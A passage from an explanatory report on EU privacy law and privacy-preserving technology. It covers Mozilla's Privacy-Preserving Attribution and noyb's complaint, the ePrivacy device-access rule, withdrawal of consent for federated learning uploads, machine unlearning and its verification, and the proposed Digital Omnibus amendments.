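Suppose a shop runs three ads, A, B and C. A report contains one number for each ad, so a customer who saw only ad B before buying produces 0, 1, 0. As in the earlier example of secure aggregation, all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Firefox draws three random numbers, say 37, 82 and 5, and sends them to Mozilla. It subtracts them from the report and sends the results, 63, 19 and 95, to Divvi Up. Two more customers' browsers do the same with their own random numbers:

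| Customer | True report (A, B, C) | Piece for Mozilla | Piece for Divvi Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 37, 82, 5 | 63, 19, 95 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 50, 11, 64 | 51, 89, 36 |
| Third | 0, 1, 0 | 8, 90, 77 | 92, 11, 23 |
| Total | 1, 2, 0 | 95, 83, 46 | 6, 19, 54 |

Each piece looks like random numbers, so neither organisation can tell which ad a customer saw. The advertiser receives only the two totals and adds them. For ad A, 95 + 6 is 101, which wraps around to 1. For ad B, 83 + 19 is 102, which wraps to 2, and for ad C the result is 0. In the real system, Mozilla and Divvi Up would each add random noise to their total before releasing it. Each report was also limited in size, for the same reason that Google clips model updates. Mozilla's post doesn't give a value for ε.

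*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2023) sets out the draft internet standard behind this design. Each browser works alone, whereas phones that use masks in federated learning have to exchange secrets with one another and repair the sum when one of them goes offline. The weakness is that Mozilla and ISRG could read every report if they combined their pieces. Firefox would hide people's network addresses by sending the pieces through a relay run by a third company, Fastly, so the combined pieces would show only that somebody had seen ad B and bought something.

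### noyb's complaint and Mozilla's defence

On 25 September 2024, the digital rights group noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian data-protection authority. The privacy activist Max Schrems founded the Vienna-based group, according to Reuters' *Mozilla hit with privacy complaint over Firefox user tracking* (2024). In its statement, *Firefox tracks you with “privacy preserving” feature* (2024), noyb conceded that PPA might be less invasive than unlimited cookie tracking, but argued that it still interfered with people's rights under the GDPR. Websites had no reason to give up cookies, so noyb expected them to use PPA as an additional way to track people.

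noyb also objected to how Mozilla had introduced the feature. Mozilla hadn't told users about it or mentioned it in its data-protection policies, and people could refuse only by finding a box in a sub-menu of the settings. A Mozilla developer had defended the default by arguing that users couldn't make an informed decision about it. noyb replied that they should be able to say yes or no, and that the feature should have been off until they did. It asked the authority to investigate, and wanted Mozilla to inform users, switch to an opt-in and delete any data it had processed unlawfully.

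Mozilla had already defended the feature in August, arguing that the combination of removing network addresses, totalling reports and adding noise broke the link between a report and a person. It believed this met the GDPR's standard for anonymous data. Only sites that Mozilla approved could take part in the test, starting with its own, including its website for web developers, where it would advertise its VPN service. According to an earlier version of Mozilla's help page, PPA was active only for people who also shared usage data with Mozilla, and the test would run on a few sites in the United States.

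Mozilla argued more broadly that advertisers will keep inventing ways to track people as long as they have a financial reason to, so browsers should offer them a harmless alternative. It also worried that regulators in some countries might restrict browsers' protections against tracking if they saw privacy and advertising as in conflict.

The claim of anonymity is convincing for the totals and probably for the separate pieces, but less convincing for what happens inside the browser. The browser keeps a list of ads its user has seen and compares it with what they buy. That list concerns an identifiable person, and under the EDPB's draft guidelines a controller needs a legal basis even for turning personal data into anonymous data. The developer's argument about informed decisions is also weak, given the evidence that good explanations help people understand differential privacy.

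If a person turned PPA off, Firefox would still accept requests from websites but silently discard them, so a site couldn't tell who had refused and treat them worse. The same mechanism would have suited an opt-in, because websites couldn't have pressured people who hadn't agreed.

TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature* reports that Mozilla stood by the feature after the complaint but offered to clear up confusion. Mozilla later admitted in *A New Way for Advertising* that the test had surprised some Firefox users and that the company needed to communicate better.

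According to its current help page, Mozilla never activated PPA for the planned test and later removed the feature from Firefox. Mozilla says that, because of delays, the results would have come too late to help the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which was writing a standard for this kind of measurement. It doesn't mention the complaint as a reason. If this account is right, the feature was switched on in people's settings but never produced a report, so Mozilla had little or nothing to delete. The Austrian authority doesn't appear to have published a decision, which leaves the dispute over the default unresolved.

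The question of consent could easily come up again. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google ended most of its own attempt to replace tracking in October 2025, after nearly five years of experiments. But the W3C continued to work on a standard, and any browser that adopts it will need a default setting. The W3C's draft, *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, also combines an aggregation service with differential privacy and strict limits on what each browser contributes.

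### When the device-access rule applies

noyb's statement relied on the GDPR, so Mozilla could answer that its reports were anonymous. That answer doesn't work against the device-access rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. Under this rule, anyone who wants to store information on a person's device, or gain access to information already stored there, needs consent unless one of two exemptions applies. People often call it the cookie rule, but it isn't limited to cookies.

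The main guidance on the scope of Article 5(3) is the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). The EDPB adopted the final version on 7 October 2024. It merged two of the draft's four criteria, leaving three, and Article 5(3) applies if an operation meets all of them. The overall changes to the text were limited, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024).

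The operation must involve "information", a broader term than personal data. The EDPB gives the example of a virus, which intrudes on a person's private sphere even if it contains no data about anyone. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment that the rule protects any information on the device, whether or not it is personal data. The rule applies regardless of who put the information there, so it covers both an email the owner wrote and a serial number the manufacturer stored.

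The information must be on a user's "terminal equipment", which means a device that can connect to a public communications network, such as a phone, laptop, connected car or smart glasses. In the final version, the EDPB clarifies that the device only needs to be able to connect, so a phone in flight mode is still protected. The protection also applies whether or not the owner knows that somebody is reading the device.

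Finally, somebody must store information on the device or gain access to information already there. Either is enough, and different parties can do the storing and the accessing. A company gains access if it takes active steps to get the information, for example by distributing software that sends it to a server. Storage has no minimum size or duration, and even storage in working memory counts.

### Results computed on the device

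The EDPB rejects an argument a company might make, that it never reads anything already stored on a phone because noisy votes and model updates don't exist until software there computes them. In a passage on local processing, the EDPB's draft says an app may use the camera, files or contact list without triggering the rule as long as the information stays on the device. But the rule may apply once somebody accesses the information, "or any derivation of this information", over the network. If a company's software sends a result back to a server, the company has gained access to stored information, even though the phone produced the result.

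*EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023), a law firm commentary on Mondaq that its writers corrected after the final version appeared, confirms that the rule covers a result that an app generates on the device and sends out, but not information that the app uses only on the device.

The GDPR and the device-access rule therefore start to apply at different times. The GDPR can apply as soon as a company's software reads somebody's messages. Under the device-access rule, access begins only when something derived from those messages leaves the phone, but the rule on storage may apply earlier, when the company puts a model or a list of questions on the phone.

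### The two exemptions

A company doesn't need consent if the sole purpose of the storage or access is to transmit a communication over a network. For instance, a phone has to send a network address to load a web page. The company also doesn't need consent if the storage or access is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. A shop can store the contents of a shopping basket without consent, because the basket wouldn't work otherwise.

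The EDPB's guidelines don't cover these exemptions, and the final version leaves them to case-by-case analysis under national law and guidance. As Mondaq notes, the relevant European guidance is still a 2012 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. Under that opinion, storage or access is necessary only if the function the user requested would fail without it, and it isn't enough that the company finds the information useful. The Working Party thought that statistics about a website's own visitors didn't meet this test but posed little privacy risk if the site took precautions, and it suggested that lawmakers add an exemption for them.

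Austrian decisions are similarly strict. The Austrian Data Protection Authority (2024) ordered changes to orf.at, the website of the country's public broadcaster, so that it would not set four cookies, including one called "UserID1", before visitors consented. In another case, the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) gave a website three weeks to stop using a cookie called "_pk_id" before consent. The analytics program Matomo uses a cookie of that name to recognise returning visitors, which a website does not need to do to show them an article.

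### Applying the rule to PPA, votes and model updates

PPA meets all three criteria. A website asks the browser to store a record of an ad, and the advertiser's site later asks for a report based on that record. The advertiser receives only totals, and Mozilla and ISRG receive only unreadable pieces. But the EDPB applies the rule even when one party instructs a device to send information and another receives it, so dividing the work between several organisations doesn't avoid it. Neither exemption applies, because someone who opens a web page hasn't asked anyone to measure its ads. Under the EDPB's reading, the feature needed consent in the EU, even if every report was anonymous. It is less clear whether Mozilla or the websites would have had to ask for it.

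To run a noisy vote on which synthetic email most resembles a person's real mail, Apple sends a list of candidates to the person's phone, which is storage. Software on the phone then compares the candidates with the person's stored emails and sends out a result derived from those stored emails, which is access. Adding random noise to the result doesn't change this, because the true choice still affects the probability of each answer. The email app works just as well without the vote, so it isn't strictly necessary for anything the owner has requested.

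Apple asks people to opt in to Device Analytics, which puts it in a better position than a company that polls phones by default. However, consent under the device-access rule must meet the GDPR's standard, and the person must have received clear and comprehensive information. Because the notice for Device Analytics doesn't mention email, a person who has read only that notice has arguably not consented to having their emails compared.

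A model update, which usually discloses more than a vote, is an even clearer case. Putting the model on the phone is storage, and retrieving the changes is access. Gboard lets people turn off "Improve for everyone" and continue typing, which suggests that the training isn't strictly necessary for the keyboard to work, though Google could argue that people want good suggestions and that training is part of providing them. Legitimate interest, which Google might rely on under the GDPR, isn't an exemption from the device-access rule. A default setting that people never chose would therefore be hard to defend in the EU. Secure aggregation would not help, and neither would Google's protected hardware, which receives the training data itself.

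The result is different when a keyboard learns its owner's spelling but the information never leaves the phone. Encrypted lookups fall between these cases. A person who searches for a landmark has requested an answer, and the phone may have to send a query to provide it. But Apple's default setting allows lookups before the owner has searched for anything, which is hard to describe as an explicit request.

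### Does the rule penalise designs that disclose less?

Suppose two companies want to know how many of their customers photograph dogs. One stores its customers' photos on its own servers and does the count there. The other leaves the photos on people's phones and collects a noisy vote from each phone. The first company has to comply with the GDPR, but it doesn't need consent under the device-access rule for the count, because it isn't reading anyone's device. The second company does need that consent, even though it learns far less about each person.

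The device-access rule also requires the same kind of consent to collect one vote at an ε of 0.1 as to copy a whole inbox. Noise and aggregation can make data anonymous under the GDPR, or help a company show that its interests outweigh the risks, but they bring no comparable benefit under this rule. A company that has to show a consent screen either way may ask for the more revealing data.

Lawyers have made this criticism more generally. The commentary in LexisNexis calls the EDPB's approach extremely expansive. Mondaq points out that if holding information in a computer's memory for a moment counts as storage, almost everything that appears in a browser is stored information, including an ordinary banner ad that tracks nobody. Few people explicitly request an ad, so the exemptions would rarely apply. Mondaq also questions whether the EDPB should be interpreting the rule, since other regulators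 enforce it in some member states.

The usual reply is that the rule protects the device as well as the data. The directive's Recital 24 treats a person's device, and any information stored on it, as part of that person's private sphere. When the EU amended the directive in 2009, it added a recital warning about software that secretly monitors people or makes their devices work for somebody else. GESTE (2024), a French association of online publishers, quotes this recital in its submission to the EDPB. The EDPB's draft gives the example of malware that uses a device's processing power to generate cryptocurrency. Such malware uses the device without the owner's permission, even if it takes no private information.

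Training a keyboard model while a phone is charging is much less harmful than that. But it uses the owner's processor and electricity to produce something the company wants, and owners can't easily check whether the noise and masks work as promised. This is close to Jeff Johnson's argument about Apple's photo lookups, that people should decide what happens to their data even if nobody can read it. The researchers Kubicek and Haddadi also supported the EDPB, welcoming its draft in *Comments to the Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3)* while suggesting changes.

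The reply gives a good reason to ask people before using their phones, but it doesn't justify treating a company that collects a noisy vote the same as one that collects the inbox. Lawmakers could exempt uploads that reveal only totals from the consent requirement, provided outsiders can verify the design. They could consider this exemption as part of the plan to move parts of the rule into the GDPR, which a later section examines.

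### National exemptions for audience measurement

Some countries allow simple audience statistics without consent. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that a website or app may need to measure its audience to work properly, and treats some measurement tools as strictly necessary. To qualify, a tool must serve only the publisher of that site or app and produce only anonymous statistics. It must not follow people across sites or combine the data with other information. Dutch telecommunications law has a separate exemption for information about the quality or effectiveness of an online service, as long as there is little or no effect on the user's privacy.

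PPA would probably not qualify for the exemption in France, because it connects an ad on one site with a purchase on another, even though the browser does this privately. The Dutch wording is more flexible because it focuses on the effect on privacy, so the noise and splitting would count in Mozilla's favour there. A keyboard maker could perhaps use either exemption to count how often people open its emoji menu. Training a language model on people's messages, or comparing their emails with synthetic ones, goes well beyond measuring an audience.

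## Withdrawing after an upload has been used

People who agree to share uploads can change their minds, but how much a company can undo depends on what it has already done with the upload. Suppose Lena turned on a setting in March that lets her phone help train her keyboard's next-word model, and now she turns it off. Her phone may not have sent a model update yet, or the update may be waiting on a server. The server may already have added the update to a total, or the company may have released a model trained on it.

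### Before the phone sends anything

Lena has the most control at this stage. The phone can cancel the training and delete any unfinished update without the company needing to know who she is. Article 7(3) of the European Union's GDPR lets her withdraw her consent at any time, and the company must make this as easy as agreeing was. If she agreed with one tap on a welcome screen, a switch three menus deep would probably not meet that requirement.

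If the company had turned training on by default, Lena would have no consent to withdraw. The company would probably rely on legitimate interest, and she would have to object under Article 21. The company must tell her about this right explicitly, separately from other information, and no later than its first communication with her. She can object by automated means, which could include a setting in the app.

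Article 21 covers only objections based on a person's own situation, and the company can sometimes override them. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, which answers questions from the Irish data-protection authority about AI models, suggests that companies go further by offering an unconditional opt-out before processing starts, or by waiting a reasonable time between collecting training data and using it. A company that does either can count it in its favour when weighing its interests against people's rights. People can use Gboard's switch without giving a reason, so it goes beyond Article 21 in that respect, but it helps only those who know it exists.

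### While the upload waits on a server

The switch stops later uploads, but not an update that has already left the phone. If the company stores that update under Lena's account name, it can find the update and delete it. Article 17 requires deletion without undue delay if she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis, or if she objects and the company has no overriding grounds. The company normally has up to a month to tell her what it has done.

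A one-month deadline doesn't help Lena much if the server will process her update tonight. If she has objected, Article 18 lets her require the company to store her data without otherwise using it until it has decided whether its grounds for processing outweigh her grounds for objecting. If she has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis, it shouldn't use the update at all.

Secure aggregation can allow a late withdrawal, but only until the server computes the total. The server can leave Lena's masked update out of the sum and treat her phone as if it had gone offline, and the other phones help remove the leftover masks.

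The bigger obstacle is that a well-designed system removes the names and addresses that would let the company find Lena's update. Under Article 11, a company that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to keep identifying information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it can't identify Lena, it must tell her so where possible. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, then don't apply unless she provides information that lets the company identify her. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR* warns against reading this as permission to ignore requests. The company should explain the problem clearly and consider any extra data she offers.

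The right to object is in Article 21, so Article 11 doesn't remove it. But Article 12(2) still lets the company refuse to act on an objection if it shows that it can't identify the person. A switch on the phone avoids this problem for future uploads, because the phone can stop sending them without identifying anyone.

Once an update has left the phone, the extra information could itself be private. Lena could give the company some unusual phrases she had typed, and it could search the stored updates for traces of them. She would then be disclosing more of her messages to have the first ones deleted.

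A less intrusive option would be a receipt: the phone could attach a new random number to each update and keep a copy. To withdraw an update, the phone would send back its number, and the server would delete the matching update. The updates would stay unlinkable as long as the phone sent each withdrawal request separately through a relay. Sending all the numbers at once would reveal to the server that the updates came from the same phone.

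Deleting everyone's uploads quickly is even simpler. If uploads become unreadable after 30 days, as in Google's example for its protected hardware, the company doesn't have to find Lena's. This limits how long the company can use her data, but it doesn't give her a way to stop that use sooner.

The GDPR gives Lena no right to erase an anonymous upload, so the designs that protect her best also leave her with the least control afterwards. Losing that control seems reasonable for a single noisy vote, which reveals little and which the company could find again only by keeping the identifier that the design removes. But an attacker may be able to recover her text from a readable model update, so it is unreasonable for her to lose control over one.

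### After the upload has entered a total

Suppose the server has added Lena's update to 6,499 others. Withdrawing consent has no retroactive effect, so the addition remains lawful, but this doesn't entitle the company to keep her data. In an example from the European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent?*, someone cancels a newsletter after a year. The publisher must delete the data it collected for the newsletter, including any profile of the person's interests. Likewise, the keyboard company would have to delete any copy it had kept of Lena's individual update.

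The total needs a separate assessment. If noise hides every participant, the total is probably anonymous and Lena has no data in it to erase. If it is still personal data, the company might rely on the exception for statistics in Article 17(3)(d). That applies only if erasure would probably make the statistical work impossible or seriously impair it, which would be hard to show for one phone in 6,500.

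Subtracting Lena's data from a published total can also expose her data. Suppose a company announces that 3,000 of 10,000 phones contain a certain phrase, and corrects this to 2,999 after she leaves. Anyone who knows she left can work out that her phone contained the phrase. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that a deletion can also expose people who stayed.

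Their simplest example uses the median, the middle value in a sorted list. Suppose five phones report 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 messages a day, and the company publishes the median, 30. The owner of the phone that reported 50 then withdraws. With four values left, the company publishes the lower of the two middle ones, 20, and the person who withdrew learns another participant's number.

Noise helps less than expected if the company publishes a new figure after every deletion. In one of Cohen and colleagues' attacks, adapted here to phones, a company counts how many phones contain each word but publishes only how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Suppose each word is on at most one genuine phone, and an attacker adds fake phones so that every word gets a multiple of three extra copies. All the remainders are then 0 or 1, so the published figure is 0. If the attacker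 withdraws two copies of "insulin", the figure rises to 1 only if a genuine phone contains that word.

Random noise would hide a single answer like this, but the attacker can restore the counts, ask about other groups of words and combine the answers to reconstruct nearly all the genuine data. This version of the attack requires a very large number of fake records. For another task, which a company could perform once with differential privacy, the team proved that an attacker needs only a few fake records, and that this number can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

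The statistic is contrived, and the attack needs a new result after each round of withdrawals. A company could defend itself by publishing results rarely and adding up the privacy loss from all of them. Cohen and colleagues propose a new definition of safe deletion, under which an attacker may learn the deleted values but nothing about the remaining people that the first result didn't already reveal. Exact totals can meet this definition, even though they reveal what Lena contributed.

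### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Once the company has trained a model on the total, Lena's rights over that model depend on whether it still contains personal data about her. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority concluded that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights don't apply to the model itself. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* notes that the EDPB seems to disagree. In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB says that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must therefore assess each model separately.

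A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for everyone whose data helped to train it: that somebody extracts personal data from the model directly, and that somebody obtains it by querying the model, even by accident. A model open to the public may need more testing than one that only employees can use. Keyboard models are closer to the public kind, since they run on phones that outsiders can examine.

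To assess whether a model is anonymous, authorities should look at how the company chose and reduced its training data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. They should also consider tests against known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction, but passing shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the company claims that its model is anonymous but its documents don't allow an authority to confirm this, the authority may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

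The opinion also covers models that a company trained without a valid legal basis. This could matter for a keyboard that trains by default, if an authority decided that legitimate interest didn't justify the training.

| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the same company uses it | Authorities decide case by case, and the unlawful training counts against a claim of legitimate interest |
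| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
| The model is anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach doesn't affect it |

In all three situations, an authority can still act against the original training. It can impose a fine or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a way a company could remedy the breach, which might make a harsher order unnecessary.

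Lena's withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. But if the model still contains her personal data, the company processes that data whenever it stores or runs the model, and it needs a legal basis to do so. If consent was its only basis, it no longer has one.

For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (February 2026), 32 authorities examined answers from 764 organisations about how they handle erasure. Many organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, with varying success, and some merely masked parts of it or replaced names with codes. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about back-ups. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up may not always be advisable, but says organisations should then keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to any system they restore. By the same logic, a company that returns to an older version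 of its model should check whose data it has removed since that version.

The enforcement examples in the report concern ordinary records. For example, a Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed. These examples don't show what a company must do about one person's influence on a shared model.

### Removing one person from a model

Research on this problem is called machine unlearning. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the person's data. In federated learning, thousands of other phones would have to repeat their computations, and Google's older system took two months to train one English model. A company could hardly retrain for every withdrawal, but it could collect requests and leave those people's data out of the next version.

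Another exact method, SISA, trains the model in separable parts. The company might divide people into 20 groups, train a small model on each and combine the models' predictions. When Lena leaves, it retrains only her group's model, which takes about a twentieth of the work. But each small model learns from less data, and a phone would have to run all 20 to suggest a word. The company also has to remember which group Lena was in, which conflicts with unlinkable uploads.

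A server that has kept past updates could try subtracting Lena's, but later updates depend on hers. Suppose a model consists of one number, which starts at 0, and each phone moves it halfway towards its own value. Lena's value is 10, so her phone moves the model to 5. The next phone's value is 4, so it moves the model down by 0.5, to 4.5. Subtracting Lena's update of 5 leaves −0.5, but without her, the second phone would have moved the model from 0 to 2.

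*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) lists several ways to approximate retraining without the removed data, including adjusting the stored updates and training in reverse on the data to be removed. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) saves selected past updates, uses them to rebuild the model without the departing participant, and adds noise to hide any remaining trace of that participant's data. In tests on images, handwriting and medical data, this was up to two to three times as fast as retraining. For a model that takes two months to train, it would still take at least several weeks.

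These methods can make privacy worse for everyone who stays. To remove Lena later, the server has to keep individual updates it could otherwise discard and be able to identify hers. Starfish, a system described in the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), reduces this risk by splitting the stored history between two servers, so neither can read it without the other. Starfish also gives a mathematical limit on how far the resulting model can be from a retrained one.

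Participants also depend on the server to carry out the removal. *EFU* (2025) notes that existing federated methods don't guarantee that it will, and don't hide from the server that someone is leaving. It proposes that the phone compute the correction and send it encrypted during a normal training round. The server would then add it to the model without being able to tell it from an ordinary update.

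### Whether anyone can check the removal

Lena can't tell just by using the keyboard whether a company has removed her data's influence from the model. The usual tests query the model about the removed data and check whether it responds like a model never trained on them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built fake removals that pass such tests.

They worked with models that classify photos. To fake the removal of a whole category, such as one person's face, they changed only the model's last layer and left what the earlier layers had learned intact. To fake the removal of individual photos, they left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognised those photos and returned answers the model had given for similar photos outside the training data. On average, three tests of the model's answers accepted 97.0% of the fakes for categories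 and 97.7% of those for individual photos.

Zhou and colleagues then designed a check that compares the values inside the model before and after the supposed removal. It looks for changes that affect the removed photos more than similar photos that should have stayed.

| Check | Fake category removals rejected | Fake photo removals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers (best of three tests) | 5.1% | 3.6% |
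| Gradients | 15.7% | 79.6% |
| Values inside the model | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The new check also accepted 98.9% of genuine category removals and 94.9% of genuine photo removals. A removal counted as genuine if the researchers had run a removal method, even an approximate one, which doesn't prove that all the data's influence was gone. When they retrained a model but left in a quarter of the data they were supposed to remove, the check still accepted 84.2% of the category removals and 64.7% of the individual photo removals.

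The main tests with individual photos removed 10% of the training data at once, far more than one phone among millions would contribute. The person checking also needs both versions of the model, the removed data and some comparison data, and has to trust that the company submitted the model it uses. A phone owner couldn't arrange this, though a regulator perhaps could.

Even a removal carried out in good faith may not protect people. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that many recent approximate unlearning methods didn't satisfactorily protect the removed records, and that some increased the risk for the records that stayed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, concludes that it is still poorly understood how accurate most unlearning methods are and whether their accuracy can be certified.

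A company could instead publish a record of its training to show that it left Lena out. But different data can produce almost identical updates to the model, so a dishonest company could forge the record by finding other people's data with the same effect as hers. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes preventing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. Such proofs can be slow. In a comparison by *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, one proof method took about half an hour for a small collection of handwritten digits and nearly seven hours for a larger collection of handwritten characters, while an older method without such proofs took 104 seconds and about 19 minutes.

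Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that designers should build verification into these systems from the start. Adding it later would be difficult if the system has already discarded the link between people and their updates.

### Differential privacy instead of deletion

A company that trains a model with differential privacy may argue that it doesn't need to remove anyone, because the model would have been nearly the same without them. The mathematics supports this argument. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes a standard called certified forgetting, which limits how much the probability of getting any particular model after a removal can differ from its probability after retraining. The standard uses the same ε and δ as differential privacy, so a company whose training already guarantees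 a certain ε for Lena meets it at that ε without changing the model.

How much that matters depends on ε. At an ε of 0.1, seeing the model's parameters can change an observer's estimate of the odds that Lena took part by at most about 11%, so removing her would achieve little. The values Google published for Gboard, such as 4.49 and 13.69, allow far larger changes, so a company with an ε that high would need other evidence, such as the attack tests the EDPB describes.

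The argument fails under a strict enough standard. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) considers a definition under which practically no test could distinguish the model after removal from one that never saw the data. Differential privacy can meet this definition, but only with an ε so close to zero that the model becomes useless. For example, if a million people take part and each has an ε of one billionth, their combined ε is only 0.001, so the model is almost the same as one trained on nobody's data.

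The guarantee must also cover everything Lena contributed. Some systems protect each message separately, and the limits add up across messages. The table assumes an ε of 0.1 per message and an observer who initially sees a 50% chance that her messages helped train the model.

| Messages from Lena | Total ε | The observer's 50% could rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |
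| 100 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A company could truthfully advertise an ε of 0.1 and still give almost no privacy guarantee to someone who types a lot. Gboard's published ε values avoid this particular problem because they cover all the data from one phone in a training run.

The ε values add up in the same way when many people leave. If 50 people withdraw from a model with an ε of 0.1 per person, the guarantee for the group has an ε of 5, so the model could differ noticeably from one trained without them. Cohen and colleagues therefore note that a company that ignores deletion requests would need an ε small enough to cover everyone who leaves. For Lena alone, the limit is still 0.1. The group limit matters more if, for example, the people leaving are a family whose messages all mention the same illness.

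*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) suggests a compromise that still removes people's data on request. The company protects the data before training, for example with differential privacy. If it later removes someone's data from the model, the removed data keeps that level of protection. Removal then takes less computation than full retraining, but the guarantee is again only as strong as the protection the company chose at the start.

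If a small ε covers everything a person contributed, the company has a good reason not to retrain an existing model every time someone leaves. It still has to delete any readable updates it has kept and stop new uploads. It also can't use Lena's stored data to train the next version, because that would be new processing after she had withdrawn, and the privacy loss would add to what the first model may already have revealed.

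## The proposed changes to European data law

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws. Three of the proposed changes would affect uploads. They would narrow the definition of personal data, move much of the device-access rule into the GDPR with more exemptions, and confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI.

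None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, have to agree on a text, and so far only the Council has a position. National ambassadors approved that position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
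|---|---|---|---|
| Whose means of identifying people count | The company's and anyone else's, if they are reasonably likely to use them | Only the company's own | Definition unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |
| Reading a device | Consent, with two exemptions | Consent with four exemptions for personal data, and the old rule for other information | Consent with six exemptions for all information |
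| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, case by case | Confirmed in Article 88c | Confirmed in Article 88bis |

The Commission's main argument for the package is that it would save money. It put the savings at €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), and said that it did not intend to weaken anyone's protection.

### A narrower definition of personal data

*EDPS v SRB* established that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The Commission proposed to write this into Article 4(1) of the GDPR. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes the proposed wording. Information would not be personal "for a given entity where that entity cannot identify" the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information also would not become personal for that entity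 merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

The Commission's sentence about later recipients goes further than the Court's ruling. Suppose a keyboard company collects noisy votes that it can't trace to individuals and passes them to an advertising firm that can. Under the Court's ruling, the votes are personal data for the firm and, indirectly, for the keyboard company. Under the Commission's wording, they would be personal data only for the firm, so the keyboard company could hand them over without a legal basis and without telling anyone.

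A company that does not share its untraceable votes would gain little from the new definition, because those votes are probably anonymous already. The definition could make more difference for model updates. Today, an update that the company can read is personal data if someone could reasonably be expected to recover a sentence from it and trace the writer. Under the Commission's wording, the company could argue that only its own likely behaviour counts, and that it has no plans to attack its users. What a hacker could do with a stolen copy might then no longer affect whether the update is personal data.

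Under the narrower definition, a company whose software searches emails on people's phones could also claim more easily that it isn't processing personal data, since it can't see the emails or identify anyone in them. If a court agreed, the GDPR would not apply to the search, and the device-access rule would be the phone owner's main protection.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026, partly because of its effect on pseudonymised data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

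Supporters reply that companies need a clear rule in the law itself. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) backs the Commission's definition and criticizes the Council for moving much of the reform into recitals, which are not binding in the same way, and into EDPB guidance. The complaint is reasonable, because a company deciding whether to pay for secure aggregation or an independent relay would invest more readily if lighter duties in return were guaranteed by law. But lawmakers could provide that certainty by writing the Court's ruling into the GDPR without the sentence on later recipients.

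In its first drafts, in early 2026, the Council removed the new definition and Article 41a, under which the Commission would have set technical criteria for deciding when pseudonymised data stops being personal for some holders. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* describes these as the proposal's two main amendments. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the deleted provisions would have affected the core structure of the GDPR.

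In their place, the Council proposes an article on pseudonymisation, numbered 25a in the October text. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it, but passing it to somebody who can would count as processing personal data again. Processors would always remain subject to the GDPR.

An earlier draft of the mandate, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dates from June and includes a recital on such transfers. Under the recital, data that becomes identifiable once a new recipient holds it is personal for both sender and recipient. This follows the Court, so the keyboard company in the example would remain responsible for the votes it passed on. The recital also calls for the EDPB to issue an opinion on which techniques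 work, after a public consultation. Overall, the legal status of noisy votes and model updates would stay about the same.

### Consent to read a device

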